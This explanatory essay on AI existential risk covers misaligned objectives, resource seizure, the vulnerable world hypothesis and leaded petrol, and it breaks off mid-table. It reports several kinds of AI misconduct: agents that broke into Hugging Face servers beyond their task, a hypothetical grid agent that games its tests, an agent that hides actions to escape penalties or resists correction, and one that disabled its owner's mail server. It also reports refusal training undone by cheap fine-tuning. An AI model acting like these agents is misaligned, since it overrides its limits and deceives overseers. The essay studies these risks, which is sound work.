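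METR could not do this with the model responsible for most of the attack, because it could not run that model. Its agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI did look into this, but an increase in probing during training could mean either that the model was acquiring a narrow habit or that it was getting better at finding useful means. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them, ideally with independent researchers.

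The most informative experiments on this incident may no longer be possible, because OpenAI has deactivated the internal model and told METR that even OpenAI's own researchers can't use it. Tests on GPT-5.6 Sol would still be useful, but it accounted for only about one in twenty of the agents involved.

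## How technology built for other ends harms people

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for information about a scorer, which they expected to find on the company's servers. Research can harm people in this way whenever an agent tries to study them or something they own. The resulting technology can do further harm. An agent may use it to pursue a goal that leaves out most of what people value, or to turn things that people depend on into energy and materials.

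### Harm done by the research itself

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an extreme example in a passage of *Human Compatible* (2019) that Thorstad quotes. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the system has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds that might work. Within weeks, it has given every person several kinds of tumor, because this is the fastest way to test the compounds.

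Most people share the goal in this example and would welcome the cure. The system favors the plan only because its goal counts nothing but the time until there is a cure. Suppose the goal counted deaths from cancer instead. One death every 3.5 seconds is about 9 million a year, so finding a cure ten years sooner would save about 90 million lives. But if the experiment failed, it might kill all 8 billion people. A system minimizing deaths would therefore reject the plan unless it thought the chance of failure was below about 1.1%. A system confident enough of success would still carry it out. To rule the plan out, the goal would also have to count the suffering of the people in the experiment, or their refusal to take part.

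Thorstad doubts that developers would need to give a superintelligent system such a crude goal. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would give everyone tumors, it refused and explained why that would be wrong. The model could recognize the plan as wrong, but it had no experiment to run and so nothing to gain from going along with it. Many agents in the Hugging Face incident carried on even though they recognized that they were going beyond their task. But breaking into servers is a far smaller wrong than giving people cancer, so their behavior doesn't show that they would have accepted Russell's plan.

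Most research needs no human subjects. The pi agent can study silicon without them, though it might want to experiment on people to learn what would make them switch it off. Some discoveries are dangerous whatever the discoverer wants, but the rest do no harm until someone uses them.

### Goals that leave things out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens when an agent's objective covers only some of the things people value. In their model, the world has attributes, which might include the amount of computing power and the cleanliness of rivers. People want more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so they have to trade some for others. People give an AI system an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the system maximizes that objective as far as it can.

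Suppose people care about only two attributes, *a* and *b*, with 10 units of resources to divide between them, and their utility is √*a* + √*b*. The square roots mean that each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility than the one before. An even split gives people √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47, the highest utility possible. An agent that values only *a* spends all 10 units on it and leaves people with √10 ≈ 3.16.

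Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such an agent settles on a final state, every attribute that its objective leaves out has fallen to its minimum. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the agent could raise its score by converting a little of it into an attribute that the objective includes, so it would not have settled yet.

People may still end up better off than they were. If they started from the even split, their utility falls by 1.31. But if they started with one unit of each and 8 units lying idle, the agent raises their utility from 2 to 3.16, even though it uses up all of *b*. Better technology can also make up for the neglect. If it doubled the resources to 20, the agent would leave people with √20 = 4.47, exactly as much as the best split of the original 10. These gains are possible only if people can make do with more of one thing and none of the other.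 Air, water and food are more like a case where utility is *a* × *b*, in which people would get 25 from an even split of 10 units and nothing from any amount of *a* alone.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which a neglectful agent eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, wherever they start. One condition is that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad for people. The other is that at least one neglected attribute can fall far enough to do that much harm. The square-root example fails the second condition because *b* can't go below zero, so people's utility never drops below 3.16.

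Suppose instead that *b* can become negative, as when a river goes from dirty to poisonous, and that the harm to people is 2⁻ᵃ + 2⁻ᵇ. Each lost unit of *b* then doubles the harm from its shortage. An even split of the 10 units gives a harm of 0.06. If the agent can push *b* down to −5 to raise *a* to 15, the harm is 32. If it can push *b* down to −10, the harm is more than 1,000. If people saw *a* and *b* as perfect substitutes, with a utility of *a* + *b*, the first condition would fail, and an agent that cared only about *a* would do them no harm.

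Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system's objective includes only the first two. Overall utility rises at first, then falls below where it began, so a short trial could be misleading. The same happens when the objective includes any other pair.

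*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a more dangerous hypothetical case, in which a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent agent would be safer because it would struggle to write a change that the engineers accepted.

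### When people's surroundings become useful

An indifferent agent is more dangerous to people if it has a use for what they depend on, and technology can give it one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved with their model of regions that an agent will then take resources from a place it doesn't care about if they help it elsewhere. Suppose the pi agent doesn't care what happens in a valley where people farm. It leaves the valley alone while it has no way to use the sunlight there. Then it develops solar panels that take 10 units of energy to build and return 30. Covering the valley with them would ruin the harvest, but it would give the agent 20 more units for computing. The agent would lose nothing it values, because its utility function doesn't include the valley.

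The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere is not enough to make an agent do so. If panels in the desert would give the agent 40 units and panels in the valley would give it 20, it can cover both places and get 60. It would spare the valley only if taking the valley's resources used more than it yielded. They find it implausible that this would be true of the Earth as a whole, where a square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

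Their reply is weaker if the agent can't work everywhere at once. With a limited number of machines, it would send them to the desert first, and the valley would be safe until the desert was full. The farmers might also defend the valley, making it harder to take. And a real system, unlike the agent in the model, would first have to work out how to strip the region.

An agent could also ruin a place without wanting anything from it. *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, describes machinery that copies itself exponentially. Waste and heat from the machinery's engineering projects could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. That timescale depends on very fast copying, but ordinary factories already pollute rivers their owners have no use for.

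### Better by whose standards?

Technology that is better for one agent can be worse for another. Bostrom gives the example of mechanized looms, which made handloom weavers' skills obsolete. Suppose that each year, looms save 1,000 cloth buyers one coin each and cost 10 weavers 50 coins each. The buyers gain 1,000 coins in total and the weavers lose 500. An economist could call this an improvement, but it would still be bad for the weavers.

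The people who bought cloth benefited from the technology that made it, but when an AI system invents something for its own ends, there may be no human who benefits. A chip that doubles the pi agent's output is better technology in Bostrom's sense even if nobody wants the digits and the power station that runs the chip displaces a town. People might still benefit by accident, for instance if the agent's research made their own electricity cheaper.

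The prediction that people will dislike the results can easily come true, as the weavers also show. Almost every important technology has made someone worse off, including those that people invented for each other. The claim that most people would be worse off is much stronger, and the claim that nobody would survive is stronger still.

### Which goals does "often" count?

MIRI makes the strongest of these claims, arguing that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, and that most states of the world it might pursue would be incompatible with human life. Not knowing which goal it will have doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as not knowing whether a lottery ticket will win doesn't give it a 50% chance.

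Marklund and colleagues state a similar claim mathematically. They compare an agent that knows nothing about the world or people's wishes with a superintelligent agent that has an arbitrary objective. The first achieves little, good or bad, like a robot with an untrained neural network that falls over and stays down. The superintelligent agent would rearrange the world to suit its objective, which would probably be far worse. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the performance levels of these two agents.

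They then calculate how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to keep a very capable agent above the threshold. The minimum is

(1 / *p*) × *D*.

Here *p* is the highest chance the agent has of being able to bring about any single outcome. *D* is larger when acceptable outcomes are rarer. The formula divides by *p* because designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Their objective therefore has to identify a long list of acceptable outcomes, so that the agent can go down the list until it finds one it can achieve.

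Suppose one outcome in 100 is acceptable, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, and designers want an acceptable result at least half the time. In the simplest version of the model, *D* is about 2.3 bits, so the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about people's preferences. That is less than 300 kilobytes, which a developer could easily supply.

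Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger amounts. They think specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But terabytes are what a complete description of one outcome would take. Picking out some acceptable outcome would take that much information only if acceptable outcomes were astronomically rare, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether they are.

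The theorem also assumes that an agent can't use what it learns about how good one outcome is to judge any other. But with human values, an agent that learns that people object to being given tumors can infer that they would object to being given malaria. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of equally good outcomes, but they still assume that the agent can't use what it learns about one group to judge another.

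Knowing what share of possible goals are bad isn't enough to estimate the risk of disaster, because the risk also depends on which goals training produces. Suppose 99% of goals unlike ours lead to disaster, 5% of goals close to ours do, and training gives a system a goal close to ours nine times in ten. The chance of disaster is then 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 14%. Raising the 99% to 100% adds only a tenth of a percentage point, but if training succeeds only half the time, the chance rises to 52%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the reliability of training matters more than the exact share of possible goals that are bad.

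MIRI is also pessimistic about training, which it expects to give AI systems goals that are only stand-ins for what their developers wanted. It compares training with natural selection, which shaped people to pass on their genes but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty foods. That taste was a reliable guide to good nutrition until people had the technology to invent junk food. If MIRI is right, an AI system's own inventions could similarly let it satisfy its goals without doing what its developers wanted, and tests they ran before it made those inventions would not reveal the problem.

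Thorstad thinks broad training makes such mistakes rarer, and notes that the known examples often involve very simple systems. One agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful and came to chop them down as quickly as possible. In new environments, it deforested the land. Its goal differed from the intended one only in lacking restraint. A goal can therefore resemble a human one in most respects and still cause harm, depending partly on what it leaves out.

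### Would some concern for people be enough?

An agent that undervalues something can behave very differently from one that ignores it. In the square-root example, suppose the agent maximizes √*a* + *w*√*b*, where *w* is the weight it gives to *b*. People still value *a* and *b* equally.

| Agent's weight on *b* | Units spent on *a* | Units spent on *b* | People's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
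| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

An agent that gives *b* half the proper weight leaves people with 95% of the best possible utility because the agent, like the people, gains most from the first few units of *b*. An agent that maximized *a* + ½*b* would have no such reason to balance the two and would put all its resources into *a*. The pi agent is more like this, since the trillionth digit is worth as much to it as the first. Partial concern therefore protects people best when the agent's other goals have diminishing returns.

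Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that even an agent that cares about a region will exploit it if its resources are worth more elsewhere than the most the agent could lose by changing the region. Similarly, the pi agent would poison a river it valued if that brought enough extra digits. An agent that spares the valley today might therefore cover it once it has better panels.

Thorstad calls one form of severe misalignment "rapid swamping," in which an agent values a goal so much that achievable progress on it could outweigh the harm of disempowering people. Better technology makes swamping easier by increasing how much progress is achievable. But Thorstad thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect training to go this badly wrong. Tipler's point about abundance is also more relevant here, because an agent that cares a little about people and values each extra digit less than the one before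 has less to gain from the valley when it has plenty of energy from elsewhere.

It also matters what the agent cares about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it, to gain a unit of energy, and can use a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it may value them more in some regions than in others. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1010 and like it that way, and a second region reads 0000.

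- If the agent cares only about the second region, it burns all four of the people's bits and uses the energy to turn the second region into 1111.
- If it gives the people's region a quarter as much weight as the second, it does the same.
- If it gives the people's region twice as much weight, it burns bits in the second region and turns the people's region into 1111.

The people lose their pattern every time because the agent's preferences about their region don't depend on what they want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the same in reality, since they think human preferences are complicated and independent of what the agent wants. That independence is doubtful for today's systems, which learn from human writing and feedback. But a system that had learned only roughly what people like could still remake their surroundings in ways they would hate.

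### Trade and law

An agent with no concern for people might still treat them well if it gained by doing so. J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser have argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. The economic principle of comparative advantage gives this argument some support. Someone who is better than a neighbor at every job can still gain by trading with them, because trading leaves more time for the jobs where the advantage is greatest.

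MIRI replies that the principle fails when one side can gain more by overpowering the other than by trading with it. Suppose that a person's work is worth 5 units a day to an agent, and that the land that feeds this person would be worth 3. The agent gains more by trading, unless a new technology raises the land's value to 8, in which case it gains more by taking the land. MIRI gives the example of horses. After people invented the automobile, they no longer needed horses for work and sent many of them to be made into glue.

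Unlike horses, people can own property and go to court. The law protects many people whose work is of no use to others, such as pensioners, and it might also protect people from AI systems. In the example, suppose the agent has a 10% chance of being caught taking the land and penalized 50 units. Taking the land is then worth 8 − 5 = 3 units on average, so the agent does better by trading. But if it learns to hide what it does more effectively and the chance falls to 5%, taking the land is worth 5.5 units on average, and the agent again does better by taking it.

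Law and trade thus depend on people or other AI systems being strong enough to enforce them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade could be an agent's easiest way to get resources, as long as the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Bostrom's warning that the pi-calculating agent would turn on people once doing so served its goal applies less to systems that still need human engineers, power companies and courts.

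### Penalizing side effects

Designers could also forbid an agent to change anything its objective doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this removes the problem in their model if the objective is otherwise correct. Suppose people have 4 units each of *a* and *b*, plus 2 spare units that could become either, and their utility is √*a* + √*b*, which is 4. An agent told to maximize *a* but leave *b* alone can add only the spare units to *a*, which raises people's utility to √6 + √4 = 4.45. Without the rule, it would also turn all of *b* into *a*, and people's utility would fall to √10 = 3.16.

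The list of things an AI should leave alone is long, and designers don't know all of it. One proposal avoids the need for a list by penalizing an AI for making the world very different from how it would have been without the AI. But a cure for cancer would also make the world very different, so a penalty strong enough to prevent every harmful side effect might also prevent the cure.

People could instead keep correcting the objective. If they start with 1 unit of *a* and 9 of *b*, their utility is 4. An agent that pursues *a* raises their utility to 4.47 when *a* and *b* are equal, then lowers it back to 4 by the time *a* reaches 9. If people change the objective when the two are equal, they keep the gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that repeated correction can work if the agent wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. The agent must also let people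 correct it, which it has reason to resist if it is trying to keep its present goals. New technology makes the timing harder because it lets the agent change more between corrections.

Another option is to limit the agent's capability. Marklund and colleagues proved, under a mild condition, that an agent whose objective contains very little information about people's preferences can still do some good if it stays close enough to a harmless default behavior. Developers already do something like this when they keep a language model close to its original version during later training. The limit reduces how much good the agent can do, so people who want a cure for cancer will be tempted to relax it.

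All these methods try to make a fixed objective safer. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that fixed objectives will become untenable in real applications because people can't specify them completely and correctly. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective. Such a machine would have reason to ask people before giving them tumors, because their answer could change what it does.

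## Discoveries that people welcome first and regret later

A machine that asks people what they want, as Russell proposes, can still give them something they come to regret, because people approve many inventions before anyone knows all the effects. This can happen even when the machine's goal takes people into account, and it can happen without AI, though AI systems that speed up research could make it more common.

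The scientist Michael Nielsen considers such discoveries the more basic danger. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that a deep understanding of nature gives people power over it, and that the truths behind helpful and harmful uses are closely related. A system good enough to find new medicines would therefore find new poisons too. His example is quantum mechanics, developed by physicists in the early twentieth century, which helped lead to semiconductors, new materials and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks people could not have had those benefits without the weapons, and he doubts that many would give up the benefits to be rid of the weapons.

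On this view, whether a powerful AI system obeys people matters less than how much power it gives to whoever directs it. An obedient system would help a doomsday cult design a virus. Developers can train a system to refuse, but others can undo the training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents.

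The history of quantum mechanics shows that one theory can have both welcome and regretted uses, but it is weaker evidence that people must accept both. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have such weapons. People can sometimes keep the knowledge and control the materials. They can also abandon a line of research, as many biologists did with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognize. Neither method would help much against a weapon that anyone could make from ordinary materials before others anticipated it.

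### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial discoveries, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet drawn a black one, and he credits luck rather than good policy.

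Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with each other. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

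A small risk per discovery adds up. If each discovery has a probability *p* of being disastrous, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* discoveries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.1%, the chance is about 10% after 100 discoveries, 50% after 693 and 63% after 1,000. Nobody has measured *p*, and the result depends heavily on it. If *p* were 0.01%, the chance after 1,000 discoveries would be about 10%.

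The formula also treats discoveries as independent, though their dangers may share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the urn contains no black balls and a 50% chance that 0.2% of its balls are black. The risk from the next discovery is still 0.1%, but the chance of a disaster within 1,000 discoveries falls to 43%. After 1,000 harmless discoveries, the chance that the urn contains black balls would have dropped from 50% to 12%. A safe record is weaker evidence about disasters that would have left nobody to record them, because any surviving record would show none.

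Bostrom accepts that the simple urn leaves things out, and suggests imagining strings between some of the balls, so that drawing one drags out others, and textures that give a clue to a ball's color. Even experts can misread these clues. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb yielded 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

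Discoveries can also protect people from other discoveries. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, notes that a pathogen can devastate one population and leave an immune one unharmed. An effective missile shield would likewise matter more if it came before the missiles. Suppose the first discovery has a 0.1% chance of being disastrous, but each discovery makes the next one 1% less likely to be disastrous than the last. The total risk is then at most 10%, however many discoveries people make.

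This is why Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. This approach would not be enough if there were a weapon with no practical defense against it.

### When research speeds up and the response does not

Making 1,000 discoveries takes a century at ten a year and a decade at a hundred a year. In the simple urn model, faster research only brings the same 63% risk forward. If people need time to deal with each discovery, faster research also changes the size of the risk.

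Nielsen describes humanity's usual strategy as "just-in-time" safety, in which people mostly allow innovation and respond to problems as they arise. If research creates one serious problem a year and people take 20 years to bring each one under control, they face about 20 problems at any time. If research becomes ten times as fast and the response still takes 20 years, they face about 200.

Part of the response is research, which AI might also speed up. If finding the cause and a remedy takes ten of the 20 years, and AI cuts that to one, each problem would last 11 years. People would still have 110 problems at once, because passing laws and replacing equipment would take as long as before.

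Faster research can make people safer. Suppose a defense arrives five years after the weapon it stops. If the whole delay is research, working ten times faster cuts the dangerous gap to six months. If most of the delay comes from building and distributing the defense, faster research hardly shortens the gap. Nielsen acknowledges that science often depends on observations that take a long time, though he expects AI to remove many of today's bottlenecks. Slow harms are particularly difficult because finding out how a chemical in the air affects children can take a whole childhood, and by then millions of people may depend on the product that releases it.

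### A century of leaded petrol

Leaded petrol (gasoline) did this kind of slow harm. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), chemists at a General Motors laboratory in Ohio poured a teaspoonful of tetraethyl lead into a test engine on 9 December 1921. The lead compound stopped "knock", a vibration that could wreck engines running on low-grade fuel. Fuel companies began adding lead the next year, and people welcomed it as a breakthrough.

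The first warnings about leaded petrol came quickly. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) describes an outbreak among workers who handled the additive at a New Jersey refinery in the 1920s. Of those affected, 80% had convulsions and five died. In April 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He repeated his concerns at a federal hearing on 20 May, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. Producers resumed after a brief pause.

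The long delay that followed was partly technical, because researchers could not widely measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*. In the 1970s, American health officials still set their threshold for concern at 60 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, roughly the level at which children have visible symptoms. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* recounts how Herbert Needleman and his colleagues showed in 1979 that lead was associated with lower intelligence scores in children who had no symptoms.

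The United States had begun removing lead from petrol four years earlier, partly because of evidence that lead was poisoning children and partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution rules. In 1986, Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, according to Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*. Nearly every country in sub-Saharan Africa still used it in 2002, but none did by 2006. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, used up its stock in July 2021.

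Lead levels in people's blood fell sharply as countries phased out leaded petrol. In the late 1970s, nearly 80% of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, and by the early 1990s fewer than 5% did. In Shanghai, the share of children above that level fell from 57.8% to 25.7% between 1997 and 1998, during the city's phase-out, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*. Bans on lead in paint and plumbing probably contributed to the American decline, but Angrand and colleagues note that it closely followed the yearly reductions in lead from petrol. They also found declines in every country they examined.

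Estimates of the total damage depend on more assumptions. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites a calculation by McFarland and colleagues that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or two to three points each. KPBS (2021) reported a United Nations estimate that the worldwide phaseout saves $2.44 trillion a year. That figure includes gains from lower crime, which are harder to trace to lead than changes in blood lead levels are.

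Leaded petrol gave drivers the smooth engines they wanted, so the harm did not require a machine to misunderstand them. But Henderson had foreseen the problem, and the industry had a financial reason to dismiss it. When the National Research Council reviewed airborne lead in 1972, several panel members and contributors had ties to oil and lead companies, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. The lead industry then used the council's report to argue that leaded petrol was safe.

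Scientists developed leaded petrol and also discovered the harm it did. Needleman's study came 57 years after the first sales, and sales did not end in Algeria until 42 years after that. Better instruments might have shortened the first period considerably, but they would have done less to shorten the second, which depended mostly on governments, refineries and cars.

### Technologies that people feared first

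Other technologies met opposition at first, but many people later welcomed them. Many people in the nineteenth century opposed vaccination against smallpox, some because they thought it dangerous or unnatural to put material from cows into human bodies. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Before the first birth from in vitro fertilization in 1978, critics warned of abnormal children and damage to the family. More than ten million children have now been born through the technique, though some religious groups still object to it.

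Nielsen thinks that for every case like leaded petrol there are thousands of innovations whose early problems people largely overcame. This is an impression, and a fair count would be difficult. People forget fears that proved unfounded, and when they abandon a technology out of fear, they never learn whether it would have turned out well.

Even a ratio of 1,000 to one would not refute Bostrom, since it is about the same as the 0.1% risk in the urn example. The ratio is reassuring about gray balls, because the benefits of the other innovations can outweigh the damage. It is less reassuring about black balls, because there might be nobody left to enjoy those benefits after one is drawn.

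### Whose judgment counts, and when?

A driver in 1922 who knew only that adding lead to petrol made her engine run smoothly would have approved of it. If she had known that researchers would later find lead in children's blood, she would probably have objected, even with the same values. People today would agree with her, so it is easy to call leaded petrol a mistake. But an AI that asked drivers in 1922 what they wanted would still have received the wrong answer, because those drivers did not know about the harm.

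People's judgment of an invention before it arrives can also differ from their judgment after living with it. Imagine an invention that makes people content to live without friends. Beforehand, 80% of a town would reject it even if they knew exactly what it would do. Twenty years after it arrives, 80% approve of it because they no longer want friends.

If only people's later judgment counts, a technology can win approval by changing the people who judge it. A drug that made everyone want it would then count as a great success. But if only their earlier judgment counts, nobody can learn from experience that they were wrong. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen music, poetry or most of the other benefits.

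Whether people's approval is good evidence for a technology depends on how their preferences changed. Those who came to accept in vitro fertilization after seeing healthy children had learned something about it, so their approval is evidence in its favor. The townspeople's approval is much weaker evidence, because the invention would have made them content whether or not their lives had become worse. In most real cases, people both learn about a technology and have their preferences changed directly by it. A technology can also damage the judgment people need to evaluate it. Lead impairs thinking, so it may have made people slightly worse at recognizing what it was doing to them.

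### The reversal test

Some dislike of new technology comes only from attachment to the way things are. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service and the other with cheaper service. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second preferred to keep the service they had, and fewer than 6% of each group chose the other group's service. Many people in both groups seem to have favored an option because they already had it.

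The reversal test is meant to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad and that decreasing it would also be bad, they are claiming that the present amount is better than the amounts on either side. Few amounts have this property, so they should explain why this one does. The President's Council on Bioethics, for example, worried about the effects of much longer lives but did not want shorter ones. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council should explain why the present human lifespan would be the best one.

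There can be good reasons to leave a human trait as it is. Evolution may already have brought it to the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. Changing the trait may be too risky, or adapting to the change may take more effort than it is worth. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, would bring little benefit and require changes to clothes, buildings and vehicles. Someone might also think that we owe benefits only to people who will exist anyway, and so have no duty to create people with better lives.

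Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, to account for such explanations. Suppose a poison in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, and a safe, permanent therapy would exactly offset the loss. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning unless they do something to prevent it. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back. But they would then be accepting the same result as if they had used the therapy without any poison, which suggests that raising intelligence would have been good in the first place.

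Leaded petrol is an easier case. Someone who opposed it in 1922 could consistently have said that even less lead in the air would be better, so the test gives no reason to suspect them of attachment to the status quo. Someone who defended the amount of lead in petrol in 1975, but didn't want more, would have had to explain why that amount was right. They could have pointed out that many older engines needed it, but those engines would wear out while the harm continued, so this was a reason to remove lead gradually.

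The test doesn't work for many inventions, because it needs a quantity that can go up or down. Inventing nuclear weapons, for example, has no obvious opposite. The test is less decisive about large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. It can also fail on questions of equality, since raising or lowering the well-being of someone who is exactly average makes society less equal. The test concerns consequences, so it can't settle whether an action breaks a duty. Clarke (2016) argues that it is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognize, and that they overlook one way to provide the explanation it requires. The test also doesn't determine whose judgment of the consequences to use. In the town without friends, people could apply it before and after the invention and reach opposite conclusions.

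The pace of research can rise or fall. People who think faster research would be bad and slower research good pass the test. Those who oppose a change in either direction have to explain why today's pace is about right. They could answer that laws and regulators have adapted to it. That is a plausible objection to making research ten times as fast, but it gives little reason to think that a pace 1% faster or slower would be worse.

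## Whether a more accurate world model makes an agent safer

If drivers in 1922 had known that leaded petrol would harm children, they would probably have opposed it, because they already cared about children. An AI system with a more accurate world model would foresee more of the harm its inventions could do, but whether it avoided that harm would depend on its goal.

Suppose two agents must each choose between two plans for a factory. Plan X yields 5 units of output and 5 units of human welfare, while plan Y yields 8 units of output and −10 units of welfare. The output-only agent values only output, and the balanced agent values the sum of output and welfare. Each has one false belief about plan Y. The output-only agent thinks it would yield only 4 units of output, and the balanced agent thinks it would yield 5 units of welfare.

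| | Output-only agent | Balanced agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of X to the agent | 5 | 10 |
| Value it expects from Y | 4 | 13 |
| True value of Y to the agent | 8 | −2 |
| Choice before correction | X | Y |
| Choice after correction | Y | X |

Correcting the output-only agent's world model lowers human welfare from 5 to −10, while correcting the balanced agent's raises it from −10 to 5. Both agents gain by their own standards, the output-only agent by 3 and the balanced agent by 12. Good's theorem about free information guarantees this kind of gain on average for the agent, but not for anyone whose utility function differs from the agent's.

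Many agents would fall between these two. Suppose an agent values output plus *w* times welfare. With correct beliefs, it values X at 5 + 5*w* and Y at 8 − 10*w*, so it chooses X if *w* is above 0.2. People may not know *w*. If an ignorant agent would build nothing and leave welfare at 0, an accurate agent is better for people on average only if the chance that *w* is above 0.2 is more than two in three. If an ignorant agent would choose between X and Y by tossing a coin, that chance only needs to be more than one in two.

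Even a well-meaning agent can do more harm after learning part of the truth. Suppose the balanced agent makes both mistakes and expects 4 units of output and 5 of welfare from plan Y. It values Y at 9 and X at 10, so it chooses X. If someone corrects only its belief about output, it values Y at 13 and switches to Y, the harmful plan. It returns to X once it also learns Y's true effect on welfare.

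### Fewer accidents

A better world model helps when an agent would have avoided a harm if it had foreseen it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that was trying to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It disabled its own mail server when it could have asked that person to change a password, and it didn't realize that its owner would lose the use of the server too. The paper compares this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI research. A machine needs to know what each action changes and what it leaves alone, but nobody can write down all the rules.

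Nothing suggests that the agent wanted to cut off its owner's mail, so it probably would not have done so if it had known how the server worked. But that knowledge would not have settled whether the agent should put its owner's orders above the other person's secret. The output-only agent would not regard the loss of welfare under plan Y as an accident.

### Why capable agents tend to have accurate models

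If accuracy makes some agents more dangerous, developers might prefer to keep those agents ignorant, but they can do this only up to a point if they also want the agents to be useful. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned an approximate model of its environment, however its developers built or trained it.

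Their theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states, where each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each possible next state. The agent always sees which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose it can handle sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who knows only how the agent acts on different goals can then work out the probability *P* of any transition with an error of at most

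√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

In the proof, the agent is offered bets on a lever that works with some unknown probability. The agent wins if it presses a left button and the lever then works at most *k* times in 100 pulls, or if it presses a right button and the lever works more than *k* times. A perfect agent presses whichever button is more likely to win. If the lever works 30% of the time, the agent presses right for every *k* up to 29 and left for every *k* from 30 up. An observer who sees where the agent switches can infer that the lever works about 30% of the time.

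The table shows the largest possible error for an event with a probability of one half.

| Longest sequence of sub-goals (*n*) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest error |
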